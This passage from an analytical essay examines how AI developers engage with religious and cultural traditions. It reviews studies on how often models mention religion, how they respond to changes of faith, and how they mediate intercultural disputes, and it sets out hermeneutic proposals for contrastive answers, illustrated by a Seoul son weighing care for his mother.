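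The experiment borrows an idea about how character forms, but it doesn't give Claude any tradition's teaching. In the *Analects*, Confucius's follower Zengzi examines himself every day on whether he has been loyal in acting for others, been trustworthy with his friends, and practised what he was taught. An accountant who examined herself every evening on her firm's code of conduct would be copying this habit without becoming more Confucian. Claude's reminder similarly consists of commitments that Anthropic chose. A good mentor might also tell someone that their commitments are mistaken, which this tool cannot do.

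Green's impression was that Anthropic is "looking for what works" and may try religious ideas to see whether they improve the model's behaviour. There is nothing wrong with borrowing techniques this way, but Anthropic would judge improvement by its existing tests. A tradition's ideas could help the company find better ways to reach its goals, but the tradition's followers would have no obvious way to question those goals.

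### Religion as a rule book

The anthropologist Webb Keane, of the University of Michigan, doubts that religions contain moral principles that a company can simply extract. He told Fauria that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book, an idea closely tied to scriptural religions, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. An AI company that relies on this idea risks favouring those traditions and distorting others, especially faiths whose followers don't see them primarily as systems of ethics.

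Shinto, the Japanese tradition of shrines and festivals, has no commandments. People mostly visit a shrine to take part in a rite or to pray for something like a safe birth. If a company asked a Shinto priest for moral principles, he could probably suggest sincerity and gratitude, and the company could add both to its list without learning why visitors rinse their hands before they pray. The list would misrepresent the priest's work even though he had cooperated fully.

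Even the division of the world into religions may be one-sided. Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of the idea of "world religions", told Fauria that people who practised what is now called Buddhism or Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. A company that invites one guest from each religion is therefore using a European classification. Taylor had the same problem finding a neutral word for both the Catholic mass and Aztec sacrifice.

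Keane was speaking about AI companies in general, and his criticism applies only partly to Anthropic. The company says it wants to learn how good character forms, which is a question more about practice than rules, and one that many traditions have a lot to say about. But "moral formation", Anthropic's name for this research, is a phrase that Christians often use. Confucians, with their long interest in self-cultivation, could adopt it easily, but an Orthodox Jew might answer that a commandment binds people whatever it does for their character. The March meeting was also entirely Christian, although Anthropic began consulting non-Christians within about a month.

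### How often models mention religion

In May 2026, the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI published a study that counted how often models mention religious traditions, which is one way to check whether they neglect them. The consortium's members come from Brigham Young University (BYU), Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva University. BYU's announcement refers to 14 models, but the full paper, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), covers 27.

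The researchers collected questions that people had asked ChatGPT and added some from faith communities. The questions are not directly about religion. Typical ones are how to practise forgiveness and whether friends may lie to each other. The researchers asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. An AI judge then scored the models' answers to 150 of the questions, giving full credit for a single mention of a religion, a practice such as prayer or meditation, or a leader such as a rabbi.

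On average, the models mentioned religion in about 8 per cent of their answers. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives these figures for three groups of questions:

| Topic | People expected religion (per cent) | Models mentioned it (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59 | 16 |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55 | 10 |
| Personal ethics | 45 | 5 |

The gap is partly a result of the design. The survey covered 343 questions, and the team kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. Respondents were also thinking of a conversation "between two ordinary people", not a chatbot, and their average rating was close to "maybe". One question was how old the universe is. GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years and got no credit because it had not mentioned creation.

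The paper's conclusion about where models leave religion out also conflicts with its results. Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention religion more readily in abstract discussions than in practical ones, such as those about grief. But in their results on the 150 questions, grief was among the topics where models mentioned religion most, and the meaning of life was among those where they mentioned it least.

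An answer may also mention a religion without describing it well. In slides from the consortium CEFE-AI (2026), an answer about happiness receives top marks because it refers to Buddhism. It lists three "flavors" of happiness, the third of which is the peace that remains when craving quietens. A Buddhist teacher might object that the end of craving is not one more flavour to choose from, because craving for pleasant experiences is what keeps people unhappy, so the reference might well fail the recognition test. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether the models mentioned religion, not whether they described it well.

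Keane's criticism also applies to this study. The four universities are Mormon, Baptist, Catholic and Jewish. The survey explained "religious" with examples such as God, commandments, repentance, holy texts, pastors and imams, and a Shinto priest would recognize little of his own practice in the questionnaire.

David Wingate, the lead researcher, says in an interview with Sinai and Synapses that secular rationalism is a principled position but not a neutral one. He wants companies to adopt a deliberate policy on religion, even if he would disagree with it. His team found almost no mention of religion in Claude's constitution or in OpenAI's equivalent. A general commitment to equal depth does not settle whether Claude should suggest a rabbi, a therapist or both to someone who has lost a child. The researchers collected their data between 5 and 19 May, so the results can't show whether the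 consultations have made any difference.

### Advice on changing religion

In a companion study, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested whether models treat religions evenly. A simulated user wrote that they had belonged to one religion all their life and felt drawn towards another. The researchers used all 182 ordered pairs of 14 identities, including atheist and agnostic, with 20 models. GPT-5.4 scored each of the 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). For each religion r, they calculated

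Δ_r = J_r − L_r,

where J_r is the average score when the user wanted to join and L_r the average when the user wanted to leave.

Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism had the highest values, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism the lowest. A low value does not always mean hostility. Models tended to support people who wanted to become agnostic, but they supported those who wanted to stop being agnostic even more. Only Claude models discouraged changes of faith on average. Of the six models the team examined most closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the religions most alike, although it warned a Jewish user that Jehovah's Witnesses had a "well-documented history of failed prophecies".

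Equal treatment is a reasonable goal, but the measure assumes that religions are memberships that people exchange. Rabbis traditionally discourage would-be converts at first, so a model that explained this would seem biased against Judaism. Israelsen and colleagues accept that some score differences may reflect real differences between religions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu drawn to the Bahá'í faith that the change was a spiritual evolution, "not a rejection of your past". Human raters and GPT-5.4 both scored this reply as encouraging, at 5.7 and 7 respectively. But Israelsen and colleagues report that the two tended to differ over replies that combine two faiths. The humans rated such replies as encouraging conversion because the user gains new beliefs, while GPT-5.4 tended to rate them as discouraging it because the user keeps the old ones. Many families in Japan visit Shinto shrines and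 hold Buddhist funerals, so people there might not see why a person would have to choose one faith.

### What would count as a change in Anthropic's terms

Anthropic has not published an account of any tradition based on the meetings, so no one can yet apply the recognition test by asking followers whether they recognise their tradition in such an account. Participants recognised that the staff took them seriously, but that does not show whether they would recognise a description of their beliefs. The company could, for instance, ask Claude to explain the Sikh duty of service and show the explanation to Sikhs who disagree about that duty, including some it had never invited.

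The themes that Nicholas heard everyone agree on are too general to help much with the new-case test. The man with the widowed mother already knows that people need one another. In China, Confucians long attacked Buddhist monks as unfilial for leaving their parents and having no children. Buddhists replied that a monk could do more for his parents by helping them towards a better rebirth than by staying at home. Both sides cared about family ties, but they would have given a son very different advice about leaving home.

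The Cosmos Institute points out that when traditions conflict, Claude reconciles them before the user sees anything. If Claude blended these two, the man might read a sensible paragraph about balancing love and independence and never learn that they disagree. To present both traditions in depth, Claude would have to tell him about the disagreement and explain the reasons on each side.

The reverse test is the hardest to pass, because Anthropic would have to treat its own outlook as one among several. A tradition would have changed the company's terms if it had altered what Anthropic counts as good behaviour for all Claude users. Suppose Confucian scholars persuaded the company that "the user" is a poor description of a son asking about his mother, since what he should do depends on what he owes her. Anthropic might then test whether Claude asks what the mother wants, for users in California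 as well as in Seoul. Li and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they sorted Reddit quarrels by a Confucian distinction.

The Cosmos Institute suggests that Anthropic, which asked the traditions how to form Claude's character, could also have asked them what people should still be able to do for themselves after years of using Claude. Religious schools have had to think about how students learn to judge well without their teachers. When the institute put the question to Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, he said the company had not measured whether Claude leaves people better able to think on their own. If a rabbi or a monk convinced Anthropic to measure this, and it made Claude less convenient as a result, the tradition would have changed one of the company's goals.

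Outsiders could check such claims if Anthropic published each revision of the constitution with the objection that prompted it, as well as the objections it rejected and its reasons. A revision that staff at first resisted would be the most convincing evidence, because they could easily have accepted an idea that already suited their plans.

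## Language models as mediators between cultures

When two people quarrel because their cultures value different things, a mediator can help each see what the other cares about and why. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, tested how well language models do this, using 1,661 short conversations between simulated speakers from different countries. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played both sides in every conversation. The team counted a mediator as successful if a speaker became more accepting of cultural difference, which is easier to measure than understanding but may differ from it.

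### The scale from denial to ethnorelativism

The team measured acceptance with the Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity, which the communication scholar Milton Bennett devised for people who train others to work or study abroad. *A Developmental Approach to Training for Intercultural Sensitivity* (Bennett, 1986) arranges attitudes to cultural difference in six stages, which the team numbered from 0 to 5.

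| Stage | Attitude to cultural difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Denial | Does not notice it or thinks it irrelevant | "Kidneys don't care what culture they're in" |
| 1. Defense | Sees it as a threat, in terms of us and them | "So what's wrong with being an American?" |
| 2. Minimization | Thinks it matters little beside what everyone shares | "We are all God's children" |
| 3. Acceptance | Sees other cultures as different but just as complex | "It's not bad or good, it's just different" |
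| 4. Adaptation | Can take another culture's point of view and act on it | An American thinks to ask about status when a talk with a Japanese colleague goes wrong |
| 5. Integration | Moves between cultures as part of who they are | Someone at home in several cultures and settled in none |

Bennett called the first three stages ethnocentric and coined "ethnorelativism" for the other three, in which people see their own culture as one among several. According to Bennett (2017), in *Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity*, people at the acceptance stage may still judge a custom to be bad, but not simply because it differs from their own.

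Bennett meant trainers to use the stages to decide what to do next. People in Defense need to hear what the two sides have in common, but that message would only confirm the views of people in Minimization, who need to notice the differences. Bennett warned that trainers who skip from Defense straight to Acceptance may make the hostility worse.

### How a test conversation runs

The scenarios come from *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025), a test of models' cultural competence, and draw on differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Each speaker has a background, a cultural value and two goals. The first goal is an everyday task, such as choosing a present for a friend, and the second brings up the disputed value. Between the third and eighth turns, one speaker receives a hidden instruction to voice the disagreement in the manner of Denial, Defense or Minimization. The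 mediator then addresses both speakers in one to four sentences, and their conversation continues through the tenth turn. GPT-4o-mini then assigns a stage to what they say.

In one of the paper's examples, Ryan, a geologist from Cyprus, and Mia, an architect from Singapore, are choosing a housewarming present for their friend Laura. Ryan suggests white lilies, but Mia wants something practical. Ryan asks whether it is good that some of Laura's new neighbours drink heavily. Mia says that heavy drinkers can be noisy and that people in Singapore value a more subdued environment. Ryan replies that Cypriots enjoy socialising and that heavy drinkers can liven a place up. On the sixth turn, Mia follows her hidden instruction to be defensive. She says, "No, that's not how it works," and calls heavy drinking immature and irresponsible.

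The mediator, played here by Claude 3.5 Haiku, tells them that they both care about "a positive living environment" and want the best for Laura. It asks what qualities each thinks make a good neighbour, and what values they might share about community and respect. It doesn't explain why a Cypriot might welcome a lively building or why a Singaporean might want a quiet one. The team's guidance to mediators for Defense is to avoid direct cultural contrasts.

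Ryan answers that social gatherings in Cyprus often create strong bonds, and that he and Mia can agree on wanting a friendly atmosphere. Mia agrees about the atmosphere but says people in Singapore want everyone to feel comfortable and safe, which often means not drinking too much. Ryan proposes a balance between fun and respect. Mia ends by saying heavy drinking often upsets that balance and a good neighbour should put other people's comfort first.

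All four of these turns count as Acceptance. The tone has improved, and Ryan's remark about bonds gives Mia something to pursue. It suggests, for instance, that he would see little to welcome in a neighbour who drank heavily alone. But Mia never pursues it. She still applies her own standard to every good neighbour, so it is hard to see why her last turn belongs two stages above her sixth.

Without a mediator, Mia and Ryan go on disagreeing until Mia says "GOOD BYE!" The team presents this as a sign of how entrenched the quarrel has become, although both speakers had instructions to end with those words when they finished. One of Ryan's replies in this version counts as Adaptation, the second-highest stage, but he only repeats that Cypriots like a lively atmosphere and calls this open-minded.

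In another conversation, the mediator asks for reasons more directly. Omar, a Mongolian student, wants to give a friend a cashmere scarf, and Kelly, an American, wants to give champagne. The mediator asks Omar what the scarf symbolises in his tradition and Kelly what makes champagne feel right, treating the American present as equally in need of explanation, as the reverse test would require. Omar explains that the scarf stands for warmth and respect, and that giving something from his heritage honours the friend's achievement more deeply. Kelly, however, answers that champagne is "like a universal way to toast" someone's success.

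### Two measures of a change in stance

The team's first measure, "trajectory AUC", rewards progress that lasts. If s(τ) is the speaker's stage at time τ, where 0 is when the mediator speaks and 1 is the end of the conversation, and s₀ is the stage just before, then

AUC = ∫₀¹ (s(τ) − s₀) dτ.

A speaker who moves from Defense to Acceptance right away and stays there scores about 2, while one who moves halfway through scores about 1.

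The second measure, W₁, detects smaller changes. GPT-4o-mini gives each stage a probability instead of choosing one, and the team calculates the Wasserstein distance between the probabilities before and after the mediator speaks. Other researchers used this distance to compare survey answers, but here the team measures it in stages and makes it positive for a move towards ethnorelativism and negative for a move away from it. Suppose a speaker is 70 per cent likely to be in Defense and 30 per cent in Minimization, then becomes equally likely to be in Minimization or Acceptance. The average stage rises from 1.3 to 2.5, so W₁ is +1.2. Both measures can range from −5 to 5.

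### What the models achieved

The researchers tested six models, now several generations old, on 158 conversations. Each model mediated once with no special advice and once with a description of the speaker's stage and the recommended response to it.

| | AUC without advice | AUC with advice | W₁ without advice | W₁ with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
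| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.28 | 1.48 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.44 | 1.54 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.25 | 1.45 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The dataset's own mediations, which also followed the advice, averaged 1.64 on the first measure and 1.54 on the second. But only 41 of the 158 mediations did better on both measures than one written without the advice. Knowing the stage seems to help somewhat on average, but not reliably.

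It is unclear how much any of the mediators helped, because the paper gives no average for conversations that continued without one. The hidden instruction made a speaker dismissive or hostile for only one turn, so GPT-4o-mini may have returned to its usual politeness whatever the mediator said.

In a separate test, the models read a whole conversation and chose the turn at which a mediator should step in. They picked the right turn between 11.3 and 35.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing, and usually chose too early. Lee, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a habit of choosing early turns whatever the speakers say. But the "right" turn was the one with the hidden instruction, and according to the dataset's labels, 84 per cent of the turns before it already touched on the disputed value. Ryan and Mia, for example, had been disagreeing about drinkers for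 two turns before the official conflict began, and a human mediator might reasonably have stepped in then.

Fine-tuning three of the smaller models on the other 1,503 conversations raised their accuracy at this to between 91.8 and 98.1 per cent. It also made two of them follow the recommended approach more closely. In conversations where both the original and the fine-tuned Llama stepped in at the right turn, the score for following the approach rose from 2.90 to 4.69 out of 5. But the speakers' progress rose only from 0.52 to 0.67, which could easily be chance.

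The trained models also struggled with unfamiliar countries. When the team removed every conversation involving China, Canada or Japan from the training data and tested the models on those conversations, Llama and Gemma scored only about 2 out of 5 for following the approach. The team attributes this to missing cultural knowledge, but the removal also cut the training set of 1,661 conversations by more than half.

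### Acceptance without understanding

People at the Acceptance stage of Bennett's scale may not understand the other culture. Bennett (2025) explains in *The Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity for Experiencing Otherness* that people reach Acceptance by learning categories that outside observers invented, such as how far a culture prefers hints to plain speech. They may respect other people's way of thinking as complex while knowing little about it. Empathy, the attempt to see a situation as someone from the other culture would, comes only with Adaptation. In CC-Mediation, more than half of the turns after the conflict count as Acceptance, but only 23 count as Adaptation.

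The team's human raters also distinguished between understanding a perspective and seeing it as legitimate. For 30 mediations, six people rated how likely they would be to come to see the other speaker's perspective as "real, legitimate, and equally valid". These ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the AUC scores. Ratings of whether the mediator had helped the speakers understand each other's positions had a correlation of only 0.37. The half of the mediations with high AUC scores averaged 2.81 and the other half averaged −0.86, a difference of more than three and a half stages, but their ratings for understanding differed by only 0.31 points on a five-point scale.

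The simulated speakers had little chance to show understanding anyway. Their instructions said their cultural value must never change, which ruled out anything like a fusion of horizons. This was partly sensible, because a person can understand a view without adopting it, and a mediator shouldn't get credit for making someone give in. But the phrases the instructions banned included "I see your point now", which people often say when they have understood something and still disagree. Lee, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real speakers may also sound accepting to save face or avoid a quarrel.

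A more direct test would have Mia explain why Ryan values a sociable building, then ask Ryan whether she got it right. With real speakers, this would come close to the recognition test. It might also expose problems with the scenario, since many Cypriots would probably deny that their culture welcomes heavy drinkers.

### Does the scale favour one tradition's ideal?

Bennett's scale can help a mediator decide what to say, because it explains why an appeal to common ground can calm one quarrel but gloss over the real disagreement in another. It also doesn't favour the West in any simple way. Bennett lists the capitalist belief in individual achievement as a form of Minimization, alongside religious and Marxist claims about all humanity. He places Westerners who romanticise another culture and despise their own in Defense, because they still treat one culture as superior.

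Bennett also denies that the scale is a guide to how people should live. He compares intercultural sensitivity to expertise in riding and repairing bicycles, which is useful to a professional cyclist but doesn't make anyone a better person. He claims only that it makes people better at dealing with cultural difference. This defence is fair when the scale guides a mediator, whose job is to deal with such differences. It is weaker when Bennett includes "being a responsible citizen in a multicultural society" among the things the higher stages improve, because that describes much of most people's lives.

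In his account of ethics, he regrets that people still judge right and wrong by ancient texts, constitutions or universal human rights, instead of consciously creating their judgements to suit the circumstances. The most developed moral outlook, he says, rests on "informed choice rather than blind obedience". A devout Muslim or an Orthodox Jew could reply that obedience need not be blind, and that someone can understand other traditions very well and still believe that God's commands bind everyone. On his scale, that belief seems to count as a failure to develop.

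Bennett reports that critics see a Western or male bias in the model's assumption that people develop in a straight line. In *Does intercultural sensitivity cross cultures* (2005), Greenholtz tested a Japanese translation of a questionnaire based on the model. The results raised doubts about whether the model's concepts carry over into other languages and cultures.

The reverse test doesn't share this bias, although it also requires the dominant tradition to appear as one option among several. It applies to descriptions of traditions, not to the people who belong to them. A chatbot can describe Christianity as one answer among others without implying that Christians should see it that way.

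The paper's third example shows that people can score higher on the scale when they stop presenting a value as universal. Ali, a Canadian student, says that making one's parents proud is a universal value, which counts as Minimization. His Chinese friend Adam says it isn't what drives him. The mediator asks how their families approach presents and celebrations, and Ali starts talking about what matters "in my background", which counts as Acceptance. A Confucian who thinks that everyone owes their parents reverence might feel that Ali had given up the most important part of his view. A mediator could have helped Adam understand why someone would believe that this duty binds everyone, without encouraging Ali to present it as a family custom. That probably wouldn't have changed Ali's score.

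## Interpretation and contrast as a third option

Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation that Gadamer worked on, is about how people come to understand views they don't share. Three papers from 2026 apply it to AI, with proposals for the records developers keep during training, the tests researchers give models, and the products people use. None of the papers reports its own experiment.

### Three proposals from the theory of interpretation

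In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) starts from the lists of principles that developers train models to follow. Stating a principle doesn't settle which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, or what to do when it conflicts with another. "Respect the user's choices" and "consider people who are not in the conversation" both sound right, but they don't settle what a chatbot should tell the man with the widowed mother. Someone has to make a further judgement, and in preference training that person is often a rater whose reasons nobody records.

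Razeghi relies on data from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), which used pairs of answers from two public collections of human ratings, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and respecting non-Western views. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. On the rest, either all the principles that applied favoured the same answer, or no principle favoured either answer.

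Even where the principles agreed, the human raters picked the other answer 28.9 per cent of the time in Anthropic's collection and 14.4 per cent in Peking University's. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. Some probably were careless, but GPT-4o may have misjudged others, and a rater may have had a good reason that was not among the 21 principles. A Confucian who preferred an answer for its reverence towards a mother could look arbitrary by this measure. Training can also change how much a principle counts. One scoring model the team trained on Anthropic's collection gave respect for non-Western views far less priority than the raters had.

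Razeghi wants developers to record why one principle overrode another, much as judges publish their reasons, so that outsiders can review the decision. He also wants them to test models on answers the models write themselves. Many tests use fixed answers, which may never include a reply that the model would often give, such as a question back to the user. If each answer gets a penalty between 0 and L for breaking the principles, Razeghi shows that

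|average penalty in use − average penalty on the test| ≤ 2L × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the test give to any set of answers. Suppose TV is 0.6 because the model asks a question back 60 per cent of the time and the test's answers never do. With L = 1, the formula allows a difference of up to 1.2, which is no help because the difference can't exceed 1 anyway. For penalties that are never negative, the bound also holds without the 2, and then the test could be wrong by up to 0.6.

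*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough change to the tests. It argues that meaning depends on context and that communities can have different valid interpretations of the same thing, which naturally conflict. An answer key can't allow for such conflicts, so the paper calls for tests that run over several exchanges, involve people as well as models, and examine how an answer fits its setting. For the man's question, researchers could watch a Korean son talk to the model for a while, then ask him and his family what they thought of its advice, instead of checking whether it recommends staying.

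Some existing tests do part of this. Kommers and colleagues cite one on cultural expectations with over 10,000 human judgements, and another that compares the norms of Chinese and American viewers of AI-generated videos. But Kommers and colleagues would judge an answer by whether it is appropriate within its own cultural framework. On its own, this standard comes close to the incorrigibility thesis, because it doesn't test whether a Confucian and a liberal could learn anything from each other.

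In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Razeghi (2026) uses "artificial horizon" for the sources, assumptions and values that an AI system works from in a given field. He wants product developers to write this horizon down, make the system follow it, show it to users and log every change. For example, an assistant for questions about scripture would show users which denomination, commentaries and view of the text's authority it relies on. A user could ask for another denomination's reading, or a historian's, and compare the two side by side. Each community would decide which horizons count as authorised, and identifiable people would answer for that decision. Developers could build most of this now, using written instructions to the model and searches limited to approved texts.

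A contrast in Taylor's sense needs both two labelled readings and a common question that they answer. Without that question, a system might produce a page about reverence from a Confucian horizon and a page about consent from a liberal one, and the man would have to work out for himself what they disagree about.

### The job abroad, answered three ways

Suppose the man mentions that he lives in Seoul and asks whether he should take the job and move his mother into a care home. In the language of personal autonomy, a chatbot might write:

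> It's natural to feel torn, but this is your life and you're allowed to choose it. Make sure the home is good and that your mother has a say in the move. Agree on regular calls and visits. If you turn the job down out of guilt, you may come to resent her. A parent who loves you will want you to be happy.

A chatbot that reports preferences might write this (the figures are invented):

> In a recent survey, 70 per cent of South Koreans agreed that grown children have a duty to look after their parents. Among men your age, 62 per cent agreed. Most people in your position would probably stay.

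The contrast needs a human constant, and dependence on others is a plausible one. Sarkissian, in *Recent Approaches to Confucian Filial Morality*, describes how Confucius connected it with filial piety. When a student objected to mourning a parent for three years, Confucius answered that children spend their first three years in their parents' arms. In the tradition that stresses autonomy, John Locke derived parents' authority from the helplessness of children and held that it ends when they can reason for themselves. A contrastive answer could therefore begin with dependence:

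> People depend on others completely when they are small, and many do again when they are old. Traditions differ about what this means for a grown son. Many people, especially in modern Western countries, think parents raise children to lead their own lives. On this view, you would still love and help your mother, but you wouldn't have to arrange your life around her. Pensions and paid carers make this possible. It protects children from parents who use their needs to control them, though it can leave old people well looked after and lonely. Confucians think you have never been separate from your mother in that way. She carried and fed you before you could do anything in return, and looking after her now, with affection and respect, is part of being her son. Confucius told sons not to travel far while their parents were alive, or at least to have a fixed destination. Fewer old people then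 end their lives among strangers, but caring for them can be a heavy burden on a son or, often, a daughter-in-law. If the home is good and your mother is willing, people who think of your life as your own would see little reason to stay. A Confucian would also ask who will sit with her, and whether she agreed only to spare you. You could ask her, perhaps together with someone she speaks frankly to, and find out whether the job can be for a fixed term or whether she could come too.

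The autonomy answer does badly on the recognition test because it mentions the son's sense of what he owes only as guilt, which informed Confucians would hardly accept as an account of filial piety. The preference answer passes only in the narrow sense that survey figures usually do.

The contrastive answer matches much of Sarkissian's account: children should care for ageing parents out of love and gratitude, avoid travelling where possible, and give them nothing to worry about except their health. But the answer leaves out obedience. According to Sarkissian, a son may object to his parents' decisions, but he must obey without resentment if they don't listen. A chatbot might well drop this requirement to make the tradition more attractive to a modern reader, which would be a mild form of translation into the dominant vocabulary.

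Adherents would also disagree about the wording. Sarkissian writes of filial duties and repaying parents. A contributor to the blog discussion *Special Relationships, Duties and Obligations*, who grew up in a fairly traditional Korean family, thinks filial piety is plausible only if people don't tie it to duties or obligations. The phrase "part of being her son" is closer to that view. It also fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics*, where being a particular person's son or daughter can be part of who someone is. Liberals might object too, since many think people who value autonomy still owe their parents a lot.

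For the new-case test, suppose the man's sister offers to take their mother in. A reader of the autonomy answer could work out that he is free to go if both women agree, but would learn nothing about how a Confucian might see it. The survey figure doesn't help, because it doesn't show whether one grown child can act for another. A reader of the contrastive answer could see that the offer removes the worry about strangers but leaves open what the man himself still gives his mother. A traditional Confucian might reply that the duty falls first on a son, and could point to the paragraph that should have mentioned it.

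The autonomy answer fails the reverse test because it presents its own view of adult life as plain fact. The preference answer describes only Koreans. Adding Swedish figures would treat the two countries alike but leave both unexplained. The contrastive answer passes, but this proves little because anyone can write an answer to fit the test.

### Whether dependence is a neutral starting point

A critic could say that the contrast takes sides by describing the situation as one of dependence. Liberals tend to see dependence as something children should outgrow, while Confucians may prefer to start with the relationship between parent and child, of which dependence is only one part. Starting with dependence also leaves out the dead, since an outsider can't observe an ancestor depending on anyone. Sarkissian notes that Mencius, an early Confucian, considered having no descendants the most unfilial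 thing. Without descendants, sacrifices to the family's ancestors would stop.

Hayashi thinks interpretation is itself partly ethnocentric. Interpreters have to begin by assuming that what they are reading is coherent and true, and their only explicit standard for a correct reading is that the two sides come to agree. Someone who reads Confucius as an author on dependence will probably find that he says a lot about it.

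But Hayashi also provides part of a reply. A constant only has to be clear enough for people to identify what they are talking about. Doctors can identify a case of brain death without settling whether brain death is death. Likewise, the man, his mother and the critic can agree that the mother can no longer manage the stairs, whatever they think follows from it. Confucius's remark about infants is further evidence that the idea of dependence was not imposed on the tradition from outside.

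The starting point should still be open to change. If Confucian readers said the real question is how the generations of a family belong together, a chatbot could start with that question instead. Liberals could then judge whether their own view makes sense as an answer to it.

### A writer with no life at stake

Gadamer thought people notice their prejudices when they meet something strange enough to put those prejudices at risk. A chatbot has no mother and no career to give up, so it is hard to see what it could risk by encountering filial piety. Razeghi thinks only human beings can understand, for this kind of reason. He cites Phillip Pinell's argument that language models lack a grounding in the world, a community to talk with and a historical tradition.

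Kommers and colleagues are more willing to say that models interpret, though not as people do. A model relates each word to the rest of a text, and they compare this to the "hermeneutic circle", in which readers understand the parts through the whole and the whole through the parts. The comparison fits the back-and-forth of reading quite well, but it doesn't cover the change in the reader's own outlook that interested Gadamer.

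But a contrast doesn't need a writer with a horizon. Taylor, whom Rothfork quotes, wants social science to provide "discursive" understanding, which people can put into words, and he distinguishes it from empathy. An account can meet this standard whether or not the system that produced it has a life of its own. Any fusion of horizons would happen in the reader. Razeghi also allows that a model's output can widen people's horizons if they question it rather than just accept it. But if a model can't find its own blind spots by having its outlook unsettled, people have to find them.

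A related objection is that the model doesn't change either. Its weights, the numbers that developers set by training and that determine its output, normally stay fixed during a conversation. If the man explains that what the chatbot called guilt is really respect, the chatbot can use this in its next reply, but the next user will meet the same model, no matter how many people have made the same correction.

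Gadamer's main examples of fusion involve old texts, which don't change while people read them, but commentators pass on what readers have learned. A model's developers would have to do this by collecting people's corrections and using them in the next version. If they recorded only which answers users preferred, preference training would discard the reasons again. Razeghi's log of changes to an artificial horizon would be more useful, because it would show who changed what and when. It might also help prevent what he calls "value lock-in", in which a company's early choices become so fixed that people mistake them for a tradition.

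### Who writes the contrast

A company that writes contrasts decides which traditions to compare, which question to compare them on and how much space each one gets. An even-handed tone can hide this influence. A Confucian would easily notice that the autonomy answer takes a side, but might not notice that a contrast had left out the best argument for staying. Razeghi uses the term "authority laundering" for when organisations treat a system's output as neutral expertise without acknowledging the value choices behind it.

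Letting communities approve the accounts of their own traditions would reduce the company's power, but someone would then have to speak for each community. The Catholic Church has bishops who can do this, but Confucianism has no comparable body, and a government that claimed the role might be more interested in obedience than in a son's right to object. Even a legitimate authority can leave out its dissenters. A woman who disagrees with her denomination's teaching about marriage may want to know how others in it have defended her position, and an assistant limited to authorised sources might not tell her.

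Razeghi does set conditions that would protect her. Users should be able to see what a horizon excludes, switch to an alternative and challenge the horizon itself. These conditions can conflict with the authority he gives to communities, since the people who control the list of horizons might refuse to add the one she needs. He doesn't say whose decision should stand. A company could reasonably let a denomination define the denomination's official view without letting it decide which other views its members may read about.

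### Disagreements within a tradition

Comparing two traditions makes each look more united than it is. Xunzi agreed with Confucius and Mencius that people naturally favour their own family but, as Sarkissian explains, denied that this preference was itself part of morality. He thought people have to learn to express it properly. In the early twentieth century, Kang Youwei attacked the traditional family as divisive and imagined a future without ancestor worship or family lineages. Liberals are divided too. Locke, for instance, thought grown children owe their parents honour for life. A contrast might also exaggerate each side's most distinctive features. GPT-4o may have done this when its answers became less like those of Finns after it was told to answer as a Finn.

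A chatbot can't go through every dispute with a man who has to reply to an employer by Friday. Razeghi's rule for when two readings differ could help it choose which disputes to mention. Under that rule, the readings should lead to different conclusions for the user, use different evidence or depend on different stated assumptions. Kang's utopia would probably not affect the man's decision about the care home. Confucians also disagree about whether a son can show respect through paid carers, and a good answer would mention that dispute because it could affect his decision directly.

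### Understanding both sides without deciding

Even a very good contrast doesn't settle whether the man should go, but it may improve the decision by showing him what to find out. A one-year contract with a fixed return date, for example, would meet some of the Confucian concerns and let him keep the job. When an AI system has to act for people who disagree, as in the hospital with the dying woman, understanding both sides is not enough, and somebody has to choose a norm.

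Another problem is that the form of the answer favours autonomy, even if every sentence is fair to Confucians. A chatbot that sets out two views and leaves the man to pick one treats him as a separate person who chooses his own values, which is the autonomy tradition's view of him.

Confucius advised people more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how he told an overly energetic student to consult his father and elder brother before putting a lesson into practice, but urged a timid one to act immediately. Confucius could be so direct because he knew them both. A chatbot that has talked with the man for ten minutes has good reason to be more cautious. It can still encourage him to discuss the decision with his mother and sister, as the contrastive answer does in part. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because he still decides by himself whether to involve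 them.

### How to test contrastive answers

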